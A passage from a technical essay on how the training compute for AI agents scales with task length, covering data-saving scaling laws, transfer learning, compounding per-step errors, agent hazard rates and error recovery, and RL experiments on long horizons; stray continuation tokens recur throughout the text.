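α*A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> = β*B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

The loss from limited size is then β/α, or 0.82, times the loss from limited data. The two together are 1.82 times the loss from limited data alone. In an infinitely large model the size term vanishes, so the data term can grow by a factor of 1.82 before the total loss is back where it started. The data term is proportional to 1/*D*<sup>0.28</sup>, so *D* can shrink by a factor of 1.82<sup>1/0.28</sup>, or about 8.5. In general:

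Greatest saving in data = (1 + β/α)<sup>1/β</sup>

The greatest saving depends only on the two exponents, because the constants *A*, *B* and *E* and the size of the original model drop out. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. It found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and re-estimated the exponents as α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The new fit also agrees better with the rest of the evidence. It recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues used for their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, whereas the original fit recommends about 70. With the new exponents, the greatest saving is a factor of about 7.1.

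Developers would get most of that saving long before reaching infinity, at a rising price in compute.

| Growth in model size | Less data, original constants | Less data, re-estimated constants | More pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times | 3.5 times | about 3 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times | 5.3 times | 17 to 19 times |
| Infinite | 8.5 times | 7.1 times | unlimited |

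Patel guesses that the largest current models have about 5 trillion parameters, compared with 100 trillion synapses in a brain. Under the scaling law, closing that twentyfold gap would cut the data needed by a factor of four to five. He estimates that humans are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than models, so by this law, size alone can't explain the difference.

The last column of the table matters more for long tasks, since the compute multiplier includes pre-training. Enlarging the model saves data but increases pre-training compute, so it lowers the multiplier only if the larger model later saves more than that extra compute on long tasks.

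### Where the limit does not apply

The factor of 7 or 8.5 holds only if the starting model is compute-optimal, and many developers deliberately train models that are not. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, but a smaller model trained on far more text is cheaper to run afterwards. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) describe current practice as using up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter. With the re-estimated constants, a compute-optimal model about four times larger than one trained at that ratio would reach the same loss with 23 times less data. An infinitely large model would need some 160 times less, or about 200 times less with the original exponents. Part of the apparent inefficiency of these smaller models therefore comes from their developers'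 choice to use more data to keep the models small.

These larger figures rely on the formula where it is least accurate. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested the additive formula on hundreds of training runs and found errors of several percent where model size and data were most out of balance. The formula adds the size and data terms, which implies that neither affects how much the other helps. In the experiments, increasing both together reduced the loss more than the formula predicts. Videau and colleagues raise the sum of the two terms to a fitted power *k* before adding *E*. On one set of runs, this cut the average error for the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%.

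The greatest saving has the same form under the new law, because two models still have equal loss whenever the sums inside the bracket are equal. But the saving is sensitive to α and β, which take new values. If the two exponents are equal, the saving is 2<sup>1/β</sup>, which is 4 for an exponent of 0.5 and 16 for an exponent of 0.25. The compute-optimal starting point is also less certain than it seemed, because the best ratio of tokens to parameters differs between the two laws by a factor of a hundred by the scale of the largest current models.

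The limit also assumes that a model learns from a stream of new text. Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with a fixed 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. When they trained with the standard recipe and repeated passes over the text, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million because it had begun to memorise its data. They then used much stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, at about 30 times the standard setting for their largest models, and the loss fell steadily as the models grew. By extrapolating to infinite model size, they estimate that the standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much data to match the loss this approach would reach.

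Training several models separately and averaging their predictions, called ensembling, saved even more data. The estimated saving was 5.17 times in the limit of infinitely many infinitely large models, and 3.75 times for an actual ensemble of five. The standard recipe used for comparison already had the best model size and number of passes over the data that the researchers could find, so this saving is in addition to what a larger model alone could provide. In March 2026, qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold saving, by the group's own figures, from an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total trained on 100 million tokens.

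Both experiments used far less text than commercial models are trained on. Kim and colleagues used up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves for the old and new recipes fell at almost the same rate. If that continues, the new recipe will save the same proportion of data at every scale. That would help a developer short of text, but a constant saving would not change the compute multiplier.

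Saving data this way also takes extra compute, since every member of an ensemble is trained on the same text many times. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an online essay from June 2026, argues that most future improvements in sample efficiency will also require more compute. For example, in synthetic bootstrapped pre-training, a model learns to write new documents related to ones in the existing collection. The resulting text provided up to about 60% of the benefit of having 20 times more real documents, but the developer had to train and run the writing model as well. The essay describes one exception, in which briefly training a model on artificial grid patterns before any language made later language training about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, saving both data and compute. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also treats unique text as limited and compute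 as unlimited, so researchers working on this problem seldom ask whether a method would save compute.

### What pre-training saves on a new task

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula describes training a model from scratch to predict general text. A developer who wants a model to do long tasks starts with a pre-trained model and needs to know how much more data the new skill takes. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues measured this for Python code in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). They trained some models only on Python, and others first on 24 billion characters of ordinary text and then on Python, a second stage called fine-tuning.

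For each fine-tuned model, the researchers worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed without pre-training to reach the same loss. They called this amount the effective data transferred, *D<sub>T</sub>*, and fitted:

*D<sub>T</sub>* = 19,000 × *D<sub>F</sub>*<sup>0.18</sup> × *N*<sup>0.38</sup>

*D<sub>F</sub>* is the amount of fine-tuning data, in characters, and *N* is the number of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters and a million characters of Python (perhaps 25,000 lines), the formula gives *D<sub>T</sub>* as about 600 million characters, so pre-training has about the same effect as multiplying the Python data by 600. With a billion characters of Python, *D<sub>T</sub>* is about 2.1 billion, which brings the total to 3.1 billion, only about three times the real data.

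Pre-training saves the most data when data on the new task are scarce, because the exponent on *D<sub>F</sub>* is small, so a thousand times more Python raises the transferred amount by a factor of only 3.5. The law fitted well only in what Hernandez and colleagues call the low-data regime, where the developer has at most a tenth of the data needed to get within 1% of the best achievable loss. With abundant data, pre-training could even do harm. Small pre-trained models never caught up with models trained only on Python, even with 10 or 100 times the data that should have been enough. The researchers called this ossification, because the pre-trained parameters seem to adapt poorly to new data.

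The content of the pre-training data also matters. When half of it was code in other programming languages, the constant rose from 19,000 to 210,000 and the exponent on *D<sub>F</sub>* fell from 0.18 to 0.096. In the example above, a million characters of Python would then be worth about 2,100 times as much, instead of 600 times. Hernandez and colleagues had expected a bigger improvement. To check whether stray Python in the ordinary text could explain their results, they added a known amount of Python to it, and concluded that most of the effect was true transfer from English.

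The exponent on model size was 0.38 for both kinds of pre-training, which suggested that it might depend only on the type of model and the new task. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) later fitted the same kind of law to models that read heart recordings. Pre-training saved data on all six tasks, but the exponent on model size was negative every time, so smaller models tended to save more. This could be peculiar to heart recordings, which are far simpler than text, but it shows that a developer can't use constants from one field in another.

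Other researchers have changed the form of the law. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) predicts the loss directly from the number of pre-training steps and the amount of fine-tuning data, and notes that there was little earlier work. *ATLAS* (2025) covers training in several human languages and gives each source language a weight for how much one of its tokens helps the model learn another language. In vision models, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that the amount of pre-training data had the most influence on later tasks, followed by model size, while fine-tuning data had a fairly modest effect.

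*Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) found, in theory and in experiments with language models, that pre-training can make the loss on a new task fall faster as data on that task accumulate than training on the pre-training data or the new task's data alone. This is the most interesting recent result for the tenfold rule. The advantage of pre-training could therefore grow as more data arrive, whereas it shrinks under the law of Hernandez and colleagues. The effect appeared only when the amount of pre-training data grew at a suitable rate relative to the new data, and it also depended on the training method.

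None of these laws covers RL. Hernandez and colleagues measured only next-token prediction and said it was unclear how far their findings would extend to training with rewards.

### Applying the transfer law to long tasks

One might hope for large savings on long tasks, because each example takes so much compute that a developer will never have many. Suppose, for illustration, that the transfer law held for long tasks, with data measured in whole episodes instead of characters, and that, as in Cotra's formula, tasks ten times longer required the same amount of effective data.

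If episodes become ten times as long, a developer with the same compute can run only a tenth as many. Effective data falls by only about a third, because 10<sup>0.18</sup> is about 1.5. A model three times as large would offset this, because 3<sup>0.38</sup> is also about 1.5. The larger model uses three times as much compute on every token, both in pre-training and in the long episodes, so the compute multiplier would be about three, well below the tenfold rule.

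The multiplier in this example is 10 raised to a ratio, the exponent on data divided by the exponent on size. With the constants for pre-training that was half code, it would be about 1.8, close to the generalisation view. If the pre-training text had to grow in proportion to the model, the figure of three would rise to about 4.4 at the best division of compute. With a negative exponent on size, as in the heart recordings, a larger model would not help. The multiplier in these examples depends heavily on how similar pre-training is to the long task, but the exponents come from small models predicting Python, and researchers would have to measure them again for agents on long jobs.

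Soon after Hernandez and colleagues published the transfer law, a commenter on an online forum used it to check Cotra's forecast. The estimate was for a model of 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters that needed 10<sup>13</sup> examples of a task with a horizon ten million times longer than pre-training's. Training only on long examples would take ten million times as much compute as training the same model on short ones. The commenter asked whether a larger model, pre-trained on short examples, could learn the task from fewer long ones.

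The estimated best model size was 1,163 times the original. That model would need about 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> long examples and about 600,000 times the total compute of the short-horizon model, a 16-fold saving. The horizon increases tenfold seven times over this range, and compute grows by an average of 6.7 times for each one, instead of 10. The commenter had expected a saving of about this size and saw little reason to change the forecast.

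However, the calculation counts only the compute the original model would have used on each long example, and a model 1,163 times larger uses 1,163 times more. With that correction, the larger model takes about 30 times more compute than training on long examples alone, so it saves nothing. At the original size, pre-training would supply only about 13% of the effective data. Under this law, ten trillion examples is far more than pre-training can replace. The multiplier of three depends on long examples being scarce and transfer supplying most of the effective data.

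The corrected result is also sensitive to the amount of effective data required. The number of long examples varies with roughly the 5.6th power of that amount, so halving it cuts the number of examples by a factor of about 47. Larger models usually need less data to reach the same loss. If the enlarged model needed a third as much effective data, total compute would be about ten times lower than without pre-training, rather than 30 times higher as in the corrected estimate.

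The commenter acknowledged other weaknesses. There is no reason to expect the constants for English and Python to hold for a task that transforms the economy, and different values could reverse the conclusion. The enlarged model would also be roughly a hundred million times bigger than the largest that Hernandez and colleagues trained.

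## How fewer errors per step make longer tasks possible

If long tasks were only chains of short steps that a model could already do, the model would need no long training examples. Making each step more reliable, through pre-training or RL on short tasks, would then let the model finish longer chains.

### The arithmetic of chains

Suppose a task has *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, whatever happened before. If any error ruins the task, the model finishes with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to one half gives the length that the model completes half the time:

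Length in steps = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

A model that gets 99% of steps right can complete a 69-step task about half the time. At 99.9% accuracy, it can complete a 693-step task just as often. When errors are rare, the task length for 50% success is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting errors tenfold lets the model complete tasks about ten times longer. If the model has to succeed 80% of the time, 99% accuracy per step is enough for only 22 steps.

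*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests made of short questions can hide progress. A model needs to get 99.31% of steps right to last 100 steps, 99.65% to last 200, and 99.83% to last 400. Each gain in accuracy is about half the size of the last, so a chart of single-step accuracy flattens out while task length keeps doubling.

The formula measures task length in steps, but the number of steps in an hour's work depends on what counts as a step. Some critics of language models count every token and conclude that long outputs are bound to go wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) counters that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text, and that the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. If so, success depends on the number of consequential decisions, which may grow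 more slowly than the output. If that number grew with the square root of task length, for example, a tenth as many errors per decision would allow tasks a hundred times longer.

### What fewer errors cost

The formula does not include compute, so suppose the error rate is proportional to training compute to the power −γ. Cutting the error rate tenfold then takes 10<sup>1/γ</sup> times as much compute.

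| γ | Compute needed to halve errors | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.2 times | 2 |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 |
| 0.3 | 10 times | about 2,150 |
| 0.154 | 90 times | about 3 million |

Compounding alone therefore does not keep the compute needed for long tasks low. Task length grows at a fixed rate as errors fall, but the developer still needs compute to reduce the errors. The tenfold rule is the case where γ equals 1. For the multiplier to be two, which is near the generalisation view, doubling the compute would have to remove nine errors out of ten.

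No established law gives the value of γ. The last row of the table comes from *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which treats the part of the pre-training loss that a better model could remove as an approximate error rate per token. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, halving that part of the loss takes about 90 times as much compute. But it is a poor measure of the abilities that long tasks require. If developers quadruple their compute every year, a 90-fold increase also takes more than three years, whereas METR has measured horizons doubling within months.

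*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct measurement. The Apple team trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and compared their accuracy on twelve benchmarks with the compute used. The negative logarithm of accuracy fell as a power of compute. If answering a question takes *n* independent steps, that logarithm is *n* times its value for one step, so the fitted exponent is also γ for the steps. But the team had to fit a separate exponent for each benchmark, and the benchmarks consist of short problems such as school mathematics, trivia and small programs. A long job that mixes several skills would eventually be limited by the skill whose errors fall most slowly.

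*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates how the number of reasoning steps that open models can sustain grows with their size. In one fit, the number of steps grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.16, so ten times more steps would take nearly two million times more parameters. However, the larger models also have more attention heads, and a formula based on the number of heads fits equally well.

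An early version of the compounding argument, in an online post, was more optimistic. Its author assumed that single-step accuracy rises by a fixed number of percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, and claimed that success on long tasks would therefore improve exponentially. A reader pointed out that if single-step accuracy is *p*, success on a task of *n* steps is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>, which is a polynomial in *p*, not an exponential. The longest task that the model completes at a given success rate does grow faster than linearly. The author accepted the correction and revised the post.

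Even the corrected claim depends on accuracy rising steadily up to 100%. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds three percentage points, taking accuracy from 90% to 93%, 96% and 99%. Task length then rises from 7 steps to 10, 17 and 69. Another tenfold increase would take accuracy to 102%, so the log-linear pattern must break down at the high accuracies that long tasks require.

### Testing execution alone

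Sinha and colleagues also tested whether models can repeat an easy step many times. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model had the knowledge it needed in the dictionary and the plan in the sequence of words, so it only had to carry out the plan.

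The researchers compared Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters with Gemma3 models of 4 to 27 billion, and made them answer without writing out their reasoning. All except the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the attempts to contain a mistake.

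Larger models lasted longer, although the task needed no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked. This supports the idea that scale alone can lengthen the tasks models can complete. But Sinha and colleagues had at most four sizes from each family and chose not to fit a scaling law, so the experiment provides no value for γ. When they tested the parts of the task separately, models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of them. Models were less accurate at keeping a running total, and less accurate still when they also had to look up the numbers.

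The models also became less accurate as the run went on, contrary to the assumption that every step carries the same risk of error. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. They then measured how often the model updated the total correctly at turn 100, whether or not the total it started from was right.

Length alone lowered accuracy somewhat, since even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start. Adding errors lowered it further. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of errors self-conditioning. A model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text follows a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost unaffected by the length of a correct history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

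Other studies also find that errors cluster:

- *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) had models repeat simple deterministic operations. Accuracy dropped sharply after roughly 10 to 300 steps, faster than independent errors would allow and long before the models ran out of room for text.
- *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites repeated runs of agents that use software tools. With the model and task held fixed, an unusual action raised the chance that the next one would also be unusual by 22.7 percentage points.
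- *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes web agents that succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history.

Developers train "thinking" models with RL to reason in writing before they answer. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may have taught the models to aim for success instead of a likely continuation, or that the models may have benefited because the test removed their earlier reasoning from the history. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped, but that works only when a task does not depend on anything older.

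If RL is the explanation, training on fairly short problems fixed a weakness that mostly harms long tasks, as the generalisation view would predict. Confirming this would take experiments that vary the training, such as RL on chained problems.

Reasoning also helped when models received all the words at once. The researchers searched for the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could add up no more than six words. R1, the thinking model built on it, managed more than 100, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps. Part of this gain comes from compute used while the model runs, not from training. The models date from 2025. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

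### Do agents have a half-life?

Real tasks do not come divided into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured task length in minutes of human working time. He assumed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute, which statisticians call a constant hazard. Each agent then has a half-life, which is its 50% horizon. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

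On this model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is within the margin of error. Ord's curves fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part fails the task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. The model also implies that high reliability is far off, because an agent that completed half of its month-long tasks would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about two and a half hours.

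People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They completed about half of the 90-minute tasks, which implies a success rate of 6% at 12 hours, but they achieved over 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures. He also noted that combining results from people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard after a new analysis of METR's data. That analysis used a more flexible curve:

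Success rate = (1/2)<sup>*x*</sup>, where *x* = (*t*/*H*)<sup>*w*</sup>

Here *t* is the length of the task, *H* is the 50% horizon and *w* sets the shape of the curve. The hazard is constant when *w* is 1, and a lower value means the apparent risk falls as the task goes on. The estimates of *w* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On a task ten times as long as their 50% horizon, an agent would succeed 6% of the time and a person 20%, compared with 0.1% under a constant hazard. The shape hardly changed from older models to newer ones, and progress came from a lower hazard throughout the task.

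But a falling curve does not show that the risk falls within any single task. Suppose half of the tasks are easy for their length and half are hard, and each kind has its own constant hazard. Both kinds contribute successes on short tasks, but nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy kind, so the average hazard seems to fall. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's can never rule out a rising hazard within each task, and can rule out a constant one only if they are steep enough to show that the hazard rises instead.

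Repeated runs of the same task can show whether an agent fails by chance or because it cannot do the task. Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks. Two attempts at the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time if luck decides every run, but half of the time if the agent can always do half of the tasks and never the others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data had the same result every time. About 60% would be expected if the runs were independent. Many failures therefore look less like random slips and more like particular things that a model cannot do.

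Zhao's reanalysis found no model whose hazard clearly declined within tasks. Runs from separate batches pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data, and for three of the five models in the newer data that allowed this test. The result is fragile. It disappeared for all ten of the strongest models in the newer data when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. It also depends on two assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm: that a task's difficulty for its length does not depend on the length, and that a long task resembles a short task that goes on for longer.

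The shape within a task affects how much longer tasks can become when a model makes fewer errors. Dividing the hazard by ten makes tasks 10<sup>1/*w*</sup> times longer, where *w* is now the shape within each task. That is 46 times if *w* is 0.6, but only about 3 times if *w* is 2, which is near Zhao's typical estimate for the strongest models. With γ at 0.3, making tasks ten times longer would take 100 times the compute if *w* is 0.6, and more than four million times if *w* is 2. Zhao notes that a high *w* need not mean that agents deteriorate as they work, since difficulty for an agent may grow faster than human working time.

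Difficulty does not seem to grow evenly with the time a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine this relationship, and found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so the multiplier probably differs between these two steps.

### Recovering from mistakes

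The chain formula treats every error as fatal, but an agent can run a test, see that it has broken something and repair it. If the agent repairs a fraction *R* of its errors, only the remaining 1 − *R* limit the length of task it can complete. An agent that errs on 1% of steps lasts about 69 steps if it repairs none of its errors, 690 if it repairs 90% of them and 6,900 if it repairs 99%.

Recovery can therefore greatly lower the compute multiplier. If more training reduces both the error rate and the share of errors left unrepaired, each with an exponent of 0.3, fatal errors fall with an exponent of 0.6 and the multiplier drops from about 2,150 to 46. An agent that repaired every error could complete tasks of any length. Near that point, a small improvement in recovery would make far longer tasks possible, which is one way the "phase transition" that Schulman suggested could happen.

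*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a model in which an agent can recover from an error before it becomes fatal. In its example, the agent has a 3% chance of introducing an error at each step, and an existing error has a 5% chance per step of becoming fatal. Half of the runs survive for about 44 steps if the agent never recovers, and for about 270 if it has a 50% chance of recovering at each step.

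Measured recovery rates vary widely. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B later repaired 19% of its faulty steps and corrected all of them in 14% of the runs that contained an error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that after a first mistake, agents failed to recover and solve the task in 69.5% of runs. In 38.5%, their written reasoning never mentioned the error. Both studies used other AI models to identify mistakes.

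*SkillHorizon* (2026) reports much higher recovery rates for five models, though the rates fell as workloads grew. Within three further checks, the models repaired 84% of failed goals in the 64K band and 70% in the 1M band, where workloads are about 16 times larger. Allowing seven checks raised both figures by only about three percentage points. The share left unrepaired nearly doubled between the two bands, which by the simple formula would roughly halve the task length that a given error rate allows. If recovery keeps getting worse with length, the multiplier will rise on longer tasks.

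Partial recovery may not help much either. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that recovered from all their errors completed more tasks, but agents that recovered from only some did about as well as those that recovered from none. Full recovery may be more common on easier tasks, which could account for part of this difference. Agents that had recovered from one error were also better at recovering from later errors of the same type, but there was little evidence that this carried over to other types.

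A developer can also catch errors by running the model several times at each step and taking a vote. If each answer is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time, which extends the task length from 69 steps to about 2,300. A majority of five extends it to about 70,000. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used a related voting rule to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. Separate copies of the model each handled one small part.

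This took extra compute to run the model but no training on long tasks. It worked because the puzzle divides into tiny moves with definite right answers, and because the copies seldom made the same mistake. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, voting brought only marginal gains. Voting also cannot supply an ability the model lacks, so it would help little with the tasks in METR's data that agents fail every time.

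## Experiments that vary the length of the training task

Researchers can measure how task length affects training by using tasks that differ, as far as possible, only in length. They have tried this with agents that play simple games, with simulated robots and with small language models. Greater length alone increased the compute needed for training and sometimes made training fail, but starting on short tasks removed much of the difficulty.

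### Sharing credit among more actions

Schulman ran one of the cleanest experiments with Jacob Hilton and Jie Tang at OpenAI. For *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, they trained agents on three simple video games, a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and a toy task built from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. All the agents started with random parameters, unlike a pre-trained language model.

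Game scores are an awkward measure of progress, because going from 5 points to 10 may take much more skill than going from 15 to 20. The researchers instead rated each agent by the least compute with which any model of the same family could reach its score. They called this intrinsic performance, *I*, and found that it followed a formula much like the pre-training laws:

*I*<sup>−β</sup> = (*N<sub>c</sub>*/*N*)<sup>α<sub>N</sub></sup> + (*E<sub>c</sub>*/*E*)<sup>α<sub>E</sub></sup>

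*N* is the number of parameters, *E* is the number of steps the agent takes in its environment during training, and the other symbols are constants fitted for each task. The researchers used this formula to calculate the best model size for a given amount of compute. The best size grew as compute raised to a power between about 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the task.

In the toy task, the agent sees a random digit at each step, names it, and immediately receives a reward of 1 or 0. No answer affects any later digit. The researchers lengthened the horizon artificially by making the training program also credit each reward to earlier answers, with less credit the further back it went. They used a number *h*, varied from 1 to 256, to set how far back the credit reached. When *h* is 1, each answer gets credit only for its own reward, but when *h* is 256, most of its credit comes from later rewards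 that it did not affect.

A reward that comes *k* steps later counts with weight γ<sup>*k*</sup>, where γ = (*h* − 1)/(*h* + 1). The rewards are independent, so the added noise is proportional to γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …, which sums to (*h* − 1)²/(4*h*). That is 0 when *h* is 1, about 2 when *h* is 10 and about 25 when *h* is 100. Averaging over proportionally more steps cancels the noise, so the number of steps needed should be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to *h*. The number of steps agents took to reach 99% accuracy followed this pattern closely, though less well at short horizons and for larger models.

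How a longer horizon affects the compute multiplier depends on which part of the scaling law it changes. If it changes only the coefficient, a tenfold longer horizon multiplies the compute by the same factor for models of every size, so a developer could measure the multiplier on small models and apply it to large ones. If it changes the exponent, the multiplier depends on model size. For example, if a tenfold longer horizon lowered the exponent for the best model size from 0.75 to 0.70, a multiplier of ten at one size would become 30 for a model 100,000 times larger.

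Hilton, Tang and Schulman found that the horizon mostly changed the coefficient. The exponent also seemed to fall somewhat at long horizons, but the larger models had not trained long enough at those horizons for a reliable measurement. The researchers warned against relying on the exact values of any of their exponents.

Because the formula includes a fixed amount, the multiplier approaches ten only at long horizons, and the researchers were unsure whether realistic tasks are ever long enough to make that amount negligible. However, the toy task leaves out exploration, because an agent that guesses at random names about one digit in ten correctly and so never has to search for its first success.

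Pre-training could change the ratio between the fixed amount and the amount that grows with *h*. The fixed amount is what the agent needs to learn the task when each answer is judged by itself, and a pre-trained model may already know most of the task in that form. If pre-training reduced only the fixed amount, the multiplier would rise towards ten. The multiplier would fall only if pre-training reduced the growing amount by a larger proportion than the fixed amount. Both amounts build up over the whole course of training, so a model that starts close to its goal should need less of each, but experiments on agents trained from scratch can't show in what proportion.

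Later work has made such laws more accurate without answering this question. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) fitted laws for two games that correctly predicted the results of training runs with up to about 100 times more compute. But a law fitted to one game can't predict how much more compute a longer version of that game would need.

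### When long training fails

The toy agents learned at every horizon, though more slowly at longer ones, but language models can do much worse. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks that keep the same rules and reasoning and vary only the number of actions needed to succeed. In Sudoku, for example, the number of empty cells sets the number of moves. According to *horizon length*, labindex's note on the study, the team was from Microsoft Research Asia and Yonsei University and worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

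RL became severely unstable on longer tasks. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that performance suddenly collapsed in runs on longer puzzles but improved steadily in runs on shorter ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the instability to difficulties with exploration and credit assignment, the two that theory predicts.

The researchers then shortened the horizon in two ways. They let the agent take larger actions, such as filling several cells at once, and they rewarded subgoals, such as completing one three-by-three block. Training became stable, and the models did better on long tasks. Letting the model choose how many cells to fill worked better than fixing the number, according to WisPaper. The lay summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports similar benefits in Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle, and in web navigation.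 Larger actions reduce the number of decisions among which credit or blame must be divided, but they don't make the puzzle itself easier, because filling three cells in one action still takes three correct digits.

Such a collapse is hard to express as a compute multiplier, because if a run gets worse as it continues, no finite amount of extra compute is enough with that method. The same small model learned the task after the method changed. The tenfold rule assumes that methods stay the same, so it can greatly underestimate the compute needed with a poor method and overestimate what is needed once developers find a better one.

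Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, used simulated robots to study offline RL, in which an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. They tested four standard methods on four difficult tasks, with up to a billion recorded steps per environment, a thousand times the usual amount. No method solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely at the hardest, which involved arranging many cubes. Making the model 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but was not enough. The same methods could solve versions with fewer objects.

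Park and colleagues traced much of the problem to the way many of these methods learn the value of a situation. The program adjusts each estimate towards its estimate for the next step, so errors pass from step to step and accumulate. The researchers tested this with a simulated combination lock, in which the agent chooses between two actions at every position and a wrong choice sends it back to the start. They varied the lock's length from 256 to 4,096 positions and compared a learner that updated its estimates from one step ahead with one that updated them from 64 steps ahead. On the longest lock, errors pass through about 4,096 successive estimates in the one-step learner and only 64 in the 64-step learner. The one-step learner got worse faster as the lock grew, and its estimates were much further from the true values. Larger models and other settings hardly improved its results.

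On the robot tasks, agents did better when they looked several steps ahead, and when they were split into one part that chooses subgoals and another that reaches them. Only a method that combined both ideas made real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them all. It did this without enlarging the original network. The later paper *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) handles long robot tasks by predicting the result of several actions at once. For language models, *HiMAC* (2026) divides the work between a planner and an executor.

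The accumulated error affects learned value estimates, which are one proposed way to give a model feedback before a task ends. If these estimates become less accurate as tasks get longer, they will be least reliable on the longest tasks, where they are most needed. The error does not directly affect the common RL method for language models, which compares the final scores of a group of attempts and has no chain of estimates.

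Long training examples may also teach short skills badly. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) describes agents trained to copy recorded behaviour labelled with goals at different distances. In the test, a perfect planner always gave them nearby subgoals, so all the agents faced the same task. Those trained on more distant goals were generally worse at reaching the nearby ones, although the decline was not steady. The proposed explanation is that a distant goal gives little information about what to do next.

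### Practising short chains first

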